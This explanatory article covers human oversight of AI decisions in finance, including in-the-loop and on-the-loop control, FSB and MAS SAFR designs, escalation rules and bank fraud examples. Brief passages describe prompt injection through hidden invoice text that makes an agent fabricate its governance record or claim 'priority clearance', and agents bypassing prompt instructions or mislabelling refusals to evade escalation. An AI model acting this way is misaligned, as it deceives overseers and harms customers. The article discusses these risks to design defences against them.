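# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI decisions in banks and insurers

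## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean in a bank or an insurer?

Banks and insurers use AI systems to pay claims, block card payments, clear fraud alerts and prepare credit decisions. "Human in the loop" and "human on the loop" are the usual names for two ways people keep control of these systems while they run. With a human in the loop, an action cannot take effect until a person approves it or takes it themselves. With a human on the loop, the action takes effect by default, and a person can stop, change or reverse it.

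A policyholder makes a £900 home insurance claim for water damage and uploads photographs and a plumber's invoice. The insurer's AI system checks the policy, compares the invoice with usual prices and proposes to pay the £900. At one insurer, that proposal waits in a queue until a claims handler opens the file and clicks "approve". If the handler is on holiday and nobody covers for them, the policyholder waits. Another insurer runs the same system but has it schedule the payment for six in the evening. A handler can see the claim on a list with a few hundred others and can remove it before six, but the payment still goes out if the handler is on holiday.

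Both insurers could truthfully tell customers that a person oversees their claims. What separates them is the result when the person does nothing.

### The causal test

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the two terms by whether the output would occur without the person. Someone is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. Someone is on the loop if the process, left alone, produces decisions on every run, but the person can prevent, modify or override a decision, or change the process itself. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

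Neither definition depends on how carefully the person reviews. A handler who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading is in the loop, because the payments would stop if the handler stopped clicking. Someone who studies every file on the evening list and lets all the payments through is on the loop, and has made no causal difference to any of them. Baum and Laux don't consider this monitoring pointless, since the handler could have stopped a faulty payment. How often reviewers actually stop faulty payments has to be measured, for example by the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors in the reviewed cases that a reviewer notices and corrects.

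Suppose the handler does pull the water-damage claim and cut it to £600. The handler is then as necessary to that outcome as an approver would be, so an observer couldn't tell the two arrangements apart from that claim alone. They differ across the full set of claims, because an approver is necessary to every payment and a supervisor only to those they change.

An approval requirement and a time-limited veto are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these two levels, and that a scale of degrees hides the change. The water-damage claim supports their argument. Distraction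 delays the payment when a person must approve it, but lets a bad payment through when the person only has a veto. Extending the veto window from six hours to six weeks makes the supervisor's job easier, but the payment still goes out if nobody acts.

The time-out rule in a firm's procedures therefore helps show which kind of oversight the firm has. If the system approves a request that nobody answers within two days, the firm has a veto window, whatever the manual calls it. If the system rejects the request instead, payments still need a person's approval, but refusals can go out without one, and a refusal is also a decision that affects the policyholder.

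Whether someone is in or on the loop also depends on the process in question. A loan officer who signs every loan is in the loop for lending, but may have no part in producing the credit score the loan depends on. The distinction can matter in law. Baum and Laux point to the *SCHUFA* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

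### In real time, after the fact, or in advance

On-the-loop control covers some very different jobs, which Baum and Laux sort by when the person can act.

In the synchronous form, a person watches the system work and can step in before a given decision takes effect, as the handler with the evening list does. The review can lag by hours and still count as synchronous, so long as it comes before the money moves. One of the paper's examples, decisions "released only after batch review", fits a little awkwardly here. If nobody can release the batch without the reviewer's approval, the paper's own definition makes that review a gate.

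In the asynchronous form, a person reads daily logs or audits the system weekly. An auditor who finds on Friday that the system has overpaid for roof repairs since Monday can have engineers adjust its parameters or retrain it. By then the insurer has already made Monday's payments, so the correction only affects the following week's decisions.

In the anticipatory form, people set limits before the system acts. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency braking, which is too fast for anyone to veto, although a person can adjust the distance at which it starts. Similarly, a bank must answer a card payment request while the customer stands at the till, so no analyst can review the transaction first, but an analyst can choose the fraud score above which the system blocks a card. Baum and Laux distinguish this from ordinary software design because it acts on a live process in a particular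 context and because people can look at the results and revise the limits. If nobody can revise a limit during the system's life, they count it as design.

In finance, many of these limits are business rules, which are explicit instructions that a firm's systems apply to every case, such as a payment limit or a condition for blocking a card. An insurer might have the rule "Send every water-damage claim above £2,000 to a handler". Under that rule, a £900 claim can go from start to finish with no human step, which the industry calls straight-through processing. For a £3,000 claim, the AI passes the decision to a person, which is called escalation. The point where the claim waits for the handler's approval is an approval gate, and if the handler changes the AI's figure, that is an override. The insurer now has layered oversight, a design that uses several arrangements at once and assigns each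 action to one by its risk.

People are in command when they set the limits of what the AI may do and review overall results, but don't handle single decisions. Whoever chose the £2,000 limit, for example, may never look at a claim. Baum and Laux would classify this limit-setting as the anticipatory form of on-the-loop control. Financial supervisors tend to treat human in command as a separate category, which is useful because a firm with people only in command has nobody in a position to stop an individual bad payment.

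### Where the words came from

The "loop" is an engineering control loop, in which a controller measures something, acts on it and measures again. From the 1960s, Sheridan and other engineers studied supervisory control, in which a computer runs the loop while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when necessary. The scales of automation came from that work.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" spread through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the human's role in an attack. In-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons would act with no human input. Baum and Laux note that the distinction in that debate bears on whether the use of force is lawful.

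Financial firms used this kind of oversight before they borrowed the terms for it. Under the maker-checker rule, also known as the four-eyes principle, one employee prepares a transaction and another approves it. For example, a clerk enters a transfer, and the system holds it until a colleague releases it. That colleague is a human in the loop by the causal test. When an AI system prepares the transfer instead, it replaces the maker, and the checker's role stays the same.

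The checker's view of the case may change, though. A checker who goes back to the invoice can form an opinion independently of the maker, but one who sees only a summary and a risk score from the AI has much less to go on. Baum and Laux add a second dimension, separate from the causal one, for whether the person could have reached the same judgement by independent means. If so, they call it complementary intelligence, as when a judge weighs a reoffending score alongside the judge's own reading of the case. If the person could not have formed that judgement without the system's picture of the world, they call it hybrid intelligence, as when a surgeon sees the edges of a tissue only through an augmented-reality overlay.

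Either kind can occur in the loop or on it, which gives four combinations, and the kinds differ by degree. Even a supervisor who overrides the system may have learned from it how to judge cases. Baum and Laux describe a clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has come over time from the warning system the clinician supervises. Something similar could happen to a fraud analyst who has worked with the same scores for years. This weakens maker-checker, which depends on the second person's independent judgment.

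The terms were in use in bank supervision by 2026. OCC (2026), a framework for bank examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has a section headed "Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Controls".

### Six forms of oversight from the Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard setters. Its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), released for consultation in June 2026, sets out twelve voluntary practices. Sound Practice 10, on human oversight, lists six common forms. The last column of the table below applies the causal test to each.

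| Form in the June draft | What people do | The FSB's example | By the causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim | In the loop |
| AI-in-the-loop | Respond to alerts from an AI that monitors performance | Staff answering automated alerts | Usually on the loop, with AI doing part of the watching |
| Human-on-the-loop | Intervene periodically or only where necessary | A chatbot that hands a frustrated customer to an employee | On the loop for routine replies, in the loop after the handover |
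| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has, set guardrails and manage its overall impact | AI with high autonomy, such as agents | On the loop, through limits set in advance |
| Kill switch | Halt or constrain the system | Disabling algorithmic trading | A tool for on-the-loop control |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's outputs | A customer disputing a refused loan | On the loop, after the decision |

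The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. Human oversight is still the tenth of the twelve practices listed in *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026). *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) highlights the changes concerning AI agents. Under the final text, agents should seek human approval at clear, risk-based triggers.

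An AI agent is an AI system that plans steps and carries them out through other software, such as a payment or claims system. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports, citing the draft, that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them. The table lists human in command separately because nobody can review every step an agent takes.

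A kill switch, a control that stops an automated system at once, is more a device than an arrangement, and it's useful only if somebody is watching. The FSB also considers gentler versions, which move a system gradually from autonomous to human operation. A bank that uses one moves its staff from on the loop to in the loop until the problem is over. Contestability doesn't fit neatly into any of Baum and Laux's three forms. An appeal comes after the decision, like an audit, but the customer starts it and it can reverse the decision.

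The chatbot in the third row is a weaker example of on-the-loop control than it looks. An employee is brought in when the software detects frustration or when requests exceed its capability. Shankar, who responded to the consultation as an individual, objected to another trigger in the same entry, a low confidence score from the AI. In his view, the FSB's list should also consider whether the oversight is independent of the system it oversees, which matters more as autonomy grows. The objection is a good one, because a system that is wrong but confident won't alert anyone, and nobody will be in a position to stop those errors unless someone also samples the conversations it rated as fine.

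### Where usage conflicts

Whether a human is "in the loop" can depend on which decision the label refers to. The Asian Banker describes a case study from the FSB's draft in which people approve every business rule before deployment, and calls this the most hands-on of the six models. That is right for the rules, since none takes effect without a person's approval. But when a rule then blocks or allows a payment, those people have only set the limits in advance. A bank could call this design "human in the loop" and be correct about a few dozen rules, but the label wouldn't describe how people oversee millions of payments.

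Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use "human in the loop" both for someone who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. The person labeling examples shapes a model before anyone relies on it. The manager is on the loop if the recommendation goes ahead unless they step in.

The sharpest disagreement is over the word "oversight". The FSB counts approving every decision as one form of it. Baum and Laux hold that human oversight in the legal sense, as in the European Union's AI Act, is a form of on-the-loop control. They define an overseer as someone whom the firm has systematically prepared and who can consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They admit that nobody has a settled standard for "substantially". On their definition, a person who must click before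 anything happens is part of the process, and the click alone doesn't make that person its overseer. They conclude that well-run supervision may protect people better than a perfunctory approval step.

This argument rests on definitions, and Baum and Laux propose their taxonomy without broadly reviewing how others use the words. It doesn't establish whether supervisors catch more than approvers do. In practice, their position is also closer to that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) than it looks from the wording. The FSB wants overseers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and in its June draft it described firms investigating staff who approve an agent's recommendations every time without changing them. Under both views, if an insurer's claims handlers approve every claim, someone else has to check that they are reading the files.

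### One person in both roles

Very often the approver and the supervisor are the same employee. Under the £2,000 rule, a handler might spend the morning reviewing large water-damage claims, which can't proceed without approval, while keeping the list of small ones open on a second screen in case something looks odd. That handler is in the loop for the large claims and on the loop for the small ones. A handler who also sits on the committee that reviews the £2,000 limit is partly in command as well.

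Baum and Laux expect this to cause trouble, though they see nothing illogical in it. The approver has a queue to clear and a stake in the process running smoothly. Familiarity with the system helps an approver work, but it can leave a supervisor too close to the system to doubt it. Baum and Laux also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

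They suggest two remedies for firms that cannot afford a separate supervisor at the front line, but don't claim that either removes the problem. One is to place independent people further back. The handler watches single decisions, someone else reviews patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer checks that the whole process meets the rules. The Financial Stability Board similarly has firms assign the monitoring of a deployed system to staff who did not help design it. The other remedy is to show handlers conflicting evidence on screen, so that a handler about to approve £3,000 for a ceiling repair also sees an independent benchmark of £1,500.

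## How does a layered system decide which actions need a human?

Before an AI agent's action takes effect, a layered system has to decide whether to allow it, hold it for a person or stop it. One published design for this step appears in Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, released on 3 July 2026 with banks and technology companies.

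SAFR is not binding. A note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a set of supervisory expectations, and that it doesn't predict what future guidance will require. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a reference model that firms can adapt to their own systems. A bank that builds everything in the SAFR paper still has to meet MAS's binding expectations separately.

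The paper claims that the speed and number of agents' decisions make "per-action oversight operationally impossible", according to a quotation on a software vendor's page, Akka's *Agentic AI for regulated finance*. Sending every action to a person anyway may achieve little. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly From capabilities to responsibilities* (2026) describes a queue that keeps growing until the reviewer approves items without reading them. This is a practitioner's description, not a measurement, but it explains why designers want to reserve people's attention for the actions that need it.

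### One payment from proposal to execution

Suppose an insurer's AI agent reads a claim for a burst pipe and proposes to pay the plumber £1,400. SAFR places a checkpoint between that proposal and the payment system. To pass it, the agent submits a "governance envelope", which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes as one structured record of the intended action, the reasons for it and the supporting evidence. Here, the envelope would hold the amount, the plumber's account and the policy number. It would also list the tools the agent used, the data it retrieved and the checks it made, such as comparing the invoice with usual prices.

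The agent identity component then looks the agent up in the firm's registry. No other check begins until it finds a match. Mastercard's Agent Pay service has a similar feature for shopping. The Paypers' *Mastercard completes first live agentic transaction in Singapore with DBS and UOB* reports that each agent has its own token and the service captures the customer's consent before a purchase.

The controls repository comes next. It is the firm's rulebook, and can hold internal policies, legal requirements, product rules and limits set by the customer. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) describes two kinds of control, generic and AI-specific. A generic control gives a definite answer, for example on whether £1,400 is within the agent's payment limit. An AI-specific control assesses something like the quality of the evidence and often produces a probability, such as how likely it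 is that the photographs show a burst pipe.

The disposition engine compares the proposal with these controls and assigns one of four outcomes:

- Auto-execute: the plumber gets the £1,400, and nobody reviews the payment individually.
- Observe: the payment also goes out, but with a flag so that somebody looks at it.
- Escalate: the payment waits for a person's decision.
- Deny: the engine blocks the payment.

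Only escalation puts a person in the loop. For an observed payment, a person is on the loop and usually reviews it after the money has gone. People influence an auto-executed payment only through the limits they set in advance. According to Akka, the engine runs again at every step, so an agent that updates a claim file, books a repairer and then pays the bill is checked three times and could get a different outcome each time.

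In SAFR, "deny" means that the engine blocks an action the agent proposed, which is different from an insurer denying a claim. If the engine blocks the £1,400 payment because the plumber's account number has changed since the last invoice, the policyholder's claim stays open and somebody has to sort out the account. To refuse the claim, the agent would have to propose a refusal, which would go through the same checkpoint. If the engine denied that proposal, the claim would not be refused.

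The audit log records each of these decisions in a form that nobody can edit without detection. Boksic lists its contents as the envelope, the agent's mandate, the outcome, the rules behind it, the basis for it and the time each stage took. The timings are useful for checking reviewers as well as agents, since they could show that a handler approved a £9,000 payment in four seconds.

### Installation and pilots

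Fintech News Singapore reports two ways to install SAFR. With native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the calls that an existing agent makes to other systems. The gateway would suit a bank that bought its agent from a vendor and can't rewrite it. It also captures the actual payment instruction, although the instruction alone may not show the reasons for the payment.

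An agent's account of its own actions can be false. Boksic reports that the SAFR paper recognises that an attacker who plants instructions in the material an agent reads could get it to submit a fabricated but internally consistent record. For example, a claimant might hide a line in a PDF invoice telling the agent to report that it has checked the price. Boksic recommends comparing the envelope the agent submits with an independent record of its traffic. Treblle, which published the article, sells software that makes such records, so it has an interest in the advice. The advice still seems right, because checking the envelope alone would not reveal a fabrication that is internally consistent.

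Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026) reproduces MAS's announcement, which reports that firms have applied SAFR in three areas. In payments and treasury, agents carry out routine transactions within set mandates. In wealth management they review documents and write structured assessments, and in client engagement they draft material for staff. Fintech News Singapore lists examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and the Singapore bank OCBC with its subsidiary Bank of Singapore. The announcement credits the pilots with efficiency and consistency but doesn't give figures on how many actions were escalated or how many errors the checkpoint stopped. It is evidence that firms can fit their systems to the framework, but offers little evidence on whether the framework sends the right cases to people.

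The wealth-management description closely resembles a system at Bank of Singapore, in which agents read tax filings, company reports and property documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published for all industries in January and updated in May, describes this system. Staff check the work after the agents have assessed the documents, and a person approves the final memo. Because the approval steps are fixed and every memo goes to a person, the system does no sorting of memos that could be tested.

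### What the routing rules look at

Certavixx Technologies, in its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, argues that controls should depend on what an AI system has authority to do and how much harm it could cause. It gives the example of one model used to draft internal research summaries, recommend credit decisions to an underwriter, and execute payments for a treasury department. The technology is the same in all three jobs, but an error in a summary wastes an analyst's time, while an error in a payment loses money.

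Boksic lists five factors that calibrate SAFR's engine: reversibility, financial materiality, severity for the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty. IMDA recommends approval gates for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, and atypical behaviour. It also suggests letting users add their own, such as approval for any purchase above a sum they choose.

Amount is the easiest criterion to turn into a business rule, because every payment has one, but it is a poor guide to actions that save the firm money. An insurer that refuses a £3,000 claim pays nothing, so a rule that escalates payments above £2,000 would not escalate the refusal. The system therefore needs a separate rule for the effect on the customer. It also needs one for delay, since a £400 boiler repair can be urgent for a household with a baby in January.

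Reversibility is hard to apply as a test. IMDA's framework lists payments as an example of irreversible actions, along with deleting data and sending messages. Taken literally, that would send every payment to a person. Another example in the same framework is looser, with an agent needing approval only for payments above a set amount. A firm can usefully ask how hard an action would be to undo, and whom it could harm in the meantime. An insurer can probably recover an overpayment from a plumber it hires every week. A bank can lift a mistaken card block in a minute, but by then the customer may have been stranded at a petrol station.

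A system needs a record of what is normal to identify what is unusual, as Boksic notes. IMDA gives the example of a delivery agent that picks a route twice as long as the median. An insurer might flag an invoice from a repairer who has never sent one before, or a claim made three days after the policy began. After a severe storm, most claims look unusual, and a rule that escalates unusual cases would send them to handlers just when they are busiest, so the firm needs a way to reset the baseline quickly.

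SAFR's five factors don't include the agent's confidence, though one of them, evidence quality, is similar. IMDA suggests showing reviewers a confidence score with each request. Confidence is safest as a routing criterion if it can only add scrutiny. A low score can send a £300 payment to a handler, but a high score shouldn't exempt a £3,000 payment from review, because the model can still be wrong.

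Some actions should go to a person because of their legal category, regardless of the amount or the score. IMDA mentions final decisions in high-risk fields and actions that may create liability. A firm's lawyers can turn this into a short list of action types that the system always escalates to a person, which is much easier to audit than a general instruction to be careful with sensitive cases.

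IMDA's framework includes a case study of Dayos, a Singapore software company. To decide how to route internal IT requests, Dayos scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them. The employee who made the request still confirms the agent's proposal, so by the causal test somebody is in the loop. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. Dayos keeps the agent out of the remaining 10%, which includes security changes, rather than relying on human approval for its most dangerous work. The case study gives no error rates, and password resets are very different from insurance claims.

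### Limits that add up, and second approvers

A limit on single payments fails if the agent makes many smaller ones. Ten payments of £1,900 to the same builder total £19,000, but none reaches a £2,000 limit. This might happen innocently, because the agent is paying for a large job in stages, or because a dishonest builder has learned where the limit is. A cumulative limit counts everything paid on one claim, to one payee or in one day. The counter has to sit outside the agents, since two agents that each track only their own payments could together pay double the limit.

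Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, uses a limit of this kind for a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. A hard cap suits payroll because the company knows roughly what it will owe. Insurance claims are harder to predict, since a cold week can burst many pipes, so it makes more sense for an insurer to escalate payments above the cap to a person than to block them.

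For the largest sums, a firm can require two approvals. Certavixx Technologies counts dual authorisation for financial transactions among the stronger controls in the Financial Stability Board's report. The firm must decide whether the AI agent counts as one of the two approvers, because if it does, only one employee has to approve the payment. If the firm wants two people, they should review different evidence, since two people who read the same AI summary are likely to miss the same mistake.

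### When nobody answers

Boksic quotes SAFR's criticism that escalation today is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline. A firm that sets a deadline also has to decide what happens when it passes. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when the approval process fails, for example because supervisors are unreachable or nobody has written an approval policy for a new type of action.

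Denial by default works well for payments and refusals. If an agent proposes to refuse a claim and no handler responds, the refusal doesn't go out and the claim stays open. The policyholder still needs a decision, so the system could pass the case to a second handler after one day and to a team leader after two, as long as silence never counts as approval.

Denying an action by default when no one responds can do damage if the action is protective. Suppose a bank's agent proposes to hold a £9,000 transfer that looks like a scam, and the hold needs an analyst's approval. If no analyst answers and the system denies the hold, the money leaves. It would be better to start a two-hour hold immediately and escalate the decision to extend it. An analyst is then on the loop for the initial hold and in the loop for the extension. A firm therefore can't rely on "deny by default" alone. For each type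 of action, it has to work out where the customer's money will be if no one responds.

### Why the agent should not choose its own route

An agent could also do the sorting itself, following an instruction in its prompt such as "Ask a handler before paying more than £2,000". IMDA advises firms to prefer fixed system-level controls, especially for riskier actions, and warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in a prompt. With a system-level control, the payment software rejects any payment above £2,000 that lacks a handler's approval, regardless of what the agent has concluded.

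The outside rule helps most when the agent's reasoning has gone wrong. An agent that mistakenly concludes that a handler has approved a payment won't ask again, but the payment software can check whether the approval exists. The same check blocks an unapproved payment when hidden text in an invoice tells the agent that the claim has "priority clearance". Fixed rules are also easier to change safely, because their effects are easier to predict than an agent's response to a reworded prompt. Before lowering the limit to £1,500, the insurer can run last month's actions through the new rule and count how many more would have gone to handlers.

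Rules have limits too. A payment threshold cannot detect a doctored photograph, and IMDA accepts that AI-based safeguards can work better where a risk is hard to define. A system can combine the two by having a model produce the score and a fixed rule determine what follows from it. Some of SAFR's controls yield only probabilities, so when Akka describes its engine as deterministic, it probably means that the same scores should always lead to the same outcome.

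Escalation rules often depend on labels the agent supplies. If an insurer requires every refusal to be escalated to a human, but the agent closes a claim as "withdrawn by customer", the rule never applies. The insurer can avoid this by basing the rule on the action's effect, so that it covers anything that closes a claim without paying it in full.

### A thousand actions a day at a household insurer

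In this invented example, a household insurer's agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, including payments, refusals, letters, requests for documents and bookings for repairers. The engine checks each action against the rules below, from top to bottom, and applies the first one that fits.

| Rule | Outcome | Actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| The action is outside the agent's mandate, such as changing a customer's bank details or paying more than £25,000 | Deny | 12 |
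| The insurer has already paid the invoice, or the payee's account fails a check | Deny | 8 |
| The action refuses a claim in whole or in part, or closes it without full payment | Escalate | 90 |
| The payment is above £2,000 | Escalate | 55 |
| The payment takes the claim above £2,000 in total, or the payee above £5,000 in a week | Escalate | 15 |
| The customer has an open complaint or a vulnerability marker on file | Escalate | 20 |
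| The claim has a fraud indicator, weak evidence or an unusual pattern | Escalate | 20 |
| The payment is between £1,000 and £2,000 | Observe | 40 |
| The payee is new to the insurer | Observe | 15 |
| A random draw selects the action from those left over | Observe | 25 |
| No other rule applies | Auto-execute | 700 |

Of the agent's 1,000 proposed actions, 700 execute automatically, 80 execute with a flag, 200 wait for a handler and the engine blocks 20. People are in the loop for a fifth of the proposals, and those 200 reviews will account for much of the design's running cost. Claims above £25,000 go straight to staff instead of the agent's queue, and two people must release the payment. If the agent proposes a payment of that size anyway, a deny rule blocks it.

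Blocking the 20 actions does not refuse anyone's claim. If the engine stops a payment because the plumber's account fails a check, it also opens a task for the claims team, who phone the plumber. Without that follow-up, the blocked payment would in effect be a refusal. The engine never confirms any of the 90 proposed refusals itself. A handler reads the file and either confirms the refusal or overrides it and pays. If no handler responds, the claim stays open and goes to someone more senior.

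Refusals are the largest group in the queue, at 45% of escalations, and raising the payment limit wouldn't remove any of them. Lowering the limit from £2,000 to £1,000 would add the 40 mid-sized payments that are now only observed, taking the queue from 200 to 240. If an insurer short of handlers auto-executed small refusals, nobody might ever review some of them, because a customer who has lost a £300 claim may not bother to appeal.

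The insurer also sets a ceiling of £250,000 a day on the total paid without approval. These payments come to about £200,000 on a normal day, so the ceiling does not affect the table. If a fault made the agent pay hundreds of invoices twice under new reference numbers, the duplicate check would miss them, but every further payment would go to a handler once the day's total reached the ceiling. Honest claims would also reach the ceiling on the day after a storm, and a manager would have to decide whether to raise it.

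Errors that break no rule are the hardest to find. Suppose the agent misreads a £90 invoice as £900. The payment is small, the plumber is a regular and the paperwork is complete, so a person will see it only if the random draw selects it. The draw takes 25 of the 725 actions that reach it, or one in 29, and the reviewer still has to notice the missing decimal point. A single misreading will almost certainly go unseen. If the agent makes the same mistake ten times a day, the chance that the draw includes at least one of them is 1 − (28/29)¹⁰, or about 30%, in a day and about 83% over five days.

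## How do banks divide decisions between AI and staff?

At least one large bank has an AI agent write rules for detecting card fraud and has its analysts approve them. The Financial Stability Board describes this arrangement in the June 2026 draft of its sound practices but doesn't name the bank. The details match those in an April 2026 announcement by Commonwealth Bank, Australia's biggest retail bank, titled *CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences*.

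The agent runs around the clock on the bank's transaction and payments data. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it assesses how serious the pattern is, analyses the context and proposes a rule. For example, if it notices cards being used for a tiny purchase at an online gift-card shop and then a large one elsewhere minutes later, it might propose blocking the large purchase. The rule goes live only if the fraud analytics team reviews and approves it. The bank's systems then apply it to each incoming payment.

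The analysts are therefore in the loop for the rule but only on the loop for the payments it decides. The rule keeps blocking purchases until they change or withdraw it.

One approval can therefore affect many people. Commonwealth Bank processes more than 20 million payments a day. A rule that blocked one in 10,000 would stop 2,000 payments a day, and if only a tenth of those were fraudulent, 1,800 would be honest. It makes sense to spend hours on a decision like that, which nobody could do for a single card payment. An analyst can run the proposed rule over last month's payments and count the honest ones it would have blocked. Counting the fraud it would have caught is harder if the fraud is new, since last month's data may contain only a few confirmed cases.

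Approval also takes time. If the agent finds a scam at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the scam continues until an analyst is available to approve the rule. The bank could let urgent rules run for a few hours before anyone reviews them, as with a temporary hold on a suspicious transfer.

### What the bank's figures can't show

The Financial Stability Board reports that the bank's systems monitored more than 80 million signals a day and that the agent has contributed to developing or updating three quarters of the card fraud rules. It also credits the agent with helping to bring fraud losses down. In the first half of the 2026 financial year, they were more than 20% lower than in the same half a year earlier. These figures give little indication of how much the agent itself achieved.

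The bank's existing fraud systems, which the agent builds on, monitor the 80 million signals, including card payments, online payments and customers' activity in the bank's digital channels. The figure therefore measures the size of the bank's monitoring, not the agent's work.

The share of rules is more relevant, but "developing or updating" could mean anything from writing a new rule to slightly changing a threshold in an old one. Three quarters of the rules also may not stop three quarters of the fraud, since a few old rules that the agent never touched could be stopping most of it.

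The fall in losses is the weakest evidence of the three, because the bank has credited it to different things. In its April announcement, Commonwealth Bank wrote that its "fraud detection technology" had played a role, which is a broader claim than the Financial Stability Board's. Two months earlier, the bank's *AI war against 'one cent' family violence perpetrators* (2026) credited scam warnings in its app with helping to cut fraud losses by 20% over the same half-year. The bank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention* describes another defence, bots that have held more than 350,000 exchanges with scammers to waste their time and learn their methods. All of these may have helped, and nobody can work out the agent's share of the fall from a single total.

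It is also unclear how much of the half-year from July to December 2025 the agent was working, because the April announcement doesn't give its start date. Scam losses, a related measure, had been falling well before that period. Commonwealth Bank (2025) reported that customers' scam losses in the second half of the 2025 financial year were 76% below their peak in the first half of 2023. Scam losses aren't the same as fraud losses, but a bank with that record might well have seen a further fall without the agent.

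A better test would be to run the agent's proposed rules silently alongside the analysts' own for a few months and count the fraudulent and honest payments each set would have blocked. The bank could also publish how many proposals its analysts rejected or rewrote. The Financial Stability Board recommends tracking such overrides and analysing their patterns.

### Money-laundering alerts

A fraud rule can block a payment on the spot. Money-laundering checks more often produce an alert, which somebody then has to investigate.

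If a student's account receives eleven transfers from strangers in a week and sends all the money abroad, the bank's monitoring system raises an alert, usually after the payments have gone. An analyst reviews the account and closes the alert if the activity looks innocent, or passes it to an investigator, who collects the records and writes up the case. A senior employee then decides whether to report the customer to the authorities. In Britain, this employee is the bank's nominated officer, who sends any report to the National Crime Agency.

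AI can do part of the work at each of these steps. Some medium-sized and large institutions told authorities they use generative AI in investigations, according to the Financial Stability Board's draft. The tools connect information from several sources and write the investigative narrative, which saves a lot of time. If the officer still decides whether to file, a person is in the loop for the report. But the officer may know about the student only from the AI's narrative. If it leaves out that the "strangers" were ten flatmates and a landlord settling bills, the officer has to check the records to find out.

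Letting the AI close alerts gives it more authority than letting it write them up. If the AI recommends closing an alert and an analyst has to confirm, the analyst is in the loop. If the AI closes alerts itself and an analyst checks a sample and can reopen them, the analyst is on the loop. If nobody checks a sample, the closures are straight-through processing. A bank that closes alerts this way could still truthfully say that a person approves every report it files.

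Ranking alerts gives the AI a milder form of the same power. It doesn't close any alerts, but one it ranks at the bottom may wait for weeks while analysts work through those above it.

Wrongly closed money-laundering alerts are hard to find because the launderer won't complain, whereas a cardholder whose payment is wrongly blocked probably will. Customers who are wrongly reported to the authorities can't correct the mistake either, since banks generally may not tell them about the report. The bank therefore has to look for its own errors, and the obvious way is to reopen a random sample of closed alerts.

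Public descriptions of these systems tend to cover how they detect a problem but not who makes the final decision. The Financial Stability Board has a case study of a digital bank that looks for the people behind mule accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. The bank's software compares a customer's face with those in its database and examines the background of the photograph. The comparison takes seconds and produces a risk alert. The case study doesn't explain whether the bank then freezes the account immediately or waits for an investigator, which matters greatly to an innocent customer flagged because the background of their photograph resembles a criminal's.

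Bank of Singapore has a clearer arrangement, in which a person approves every source-of-wealth memo, but it covers client vetting, not payment alerts.

### Credit

In a typical design for credit card applications, a model scores each application and the bank compares the score with two cut-offs. The bank automatically approves applications that score above the upper cut-off and refuses those below the lower one. Applications in between go to an underwriter, an employee who assesses credit risk, and the customer waits for a decision.

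The underwriter is in the loop only for that middle group. A refused customer may get a human review by appealing, but the refusal stands if they don't appeal. Moving the two cut-offs closer together would send fewer applications to the underwriter without any change to the model, so whoever sets the cut-offs can have more influence over lending than any underwriter.

The Financial Stability Board reports that several banks already use AI models to approve or decline credit requests automatically, mainly for cards and car loans, including requests for a higher limit. These are older, predictive models, such as neural networks and gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees), rather than AI agents.

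In business lending, a person more often makes the final decision. One medium-sized regional bank described in the draft built an "AI Approver Assistant" for loans to small and medium-sized firms. Generative AI extracts figures from the applicant's documents, writes the credit narrative and flags risks for a human approver. The time needed to prepare a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes. Approvers rated more than 70% of the AI's text as valuable reference material.

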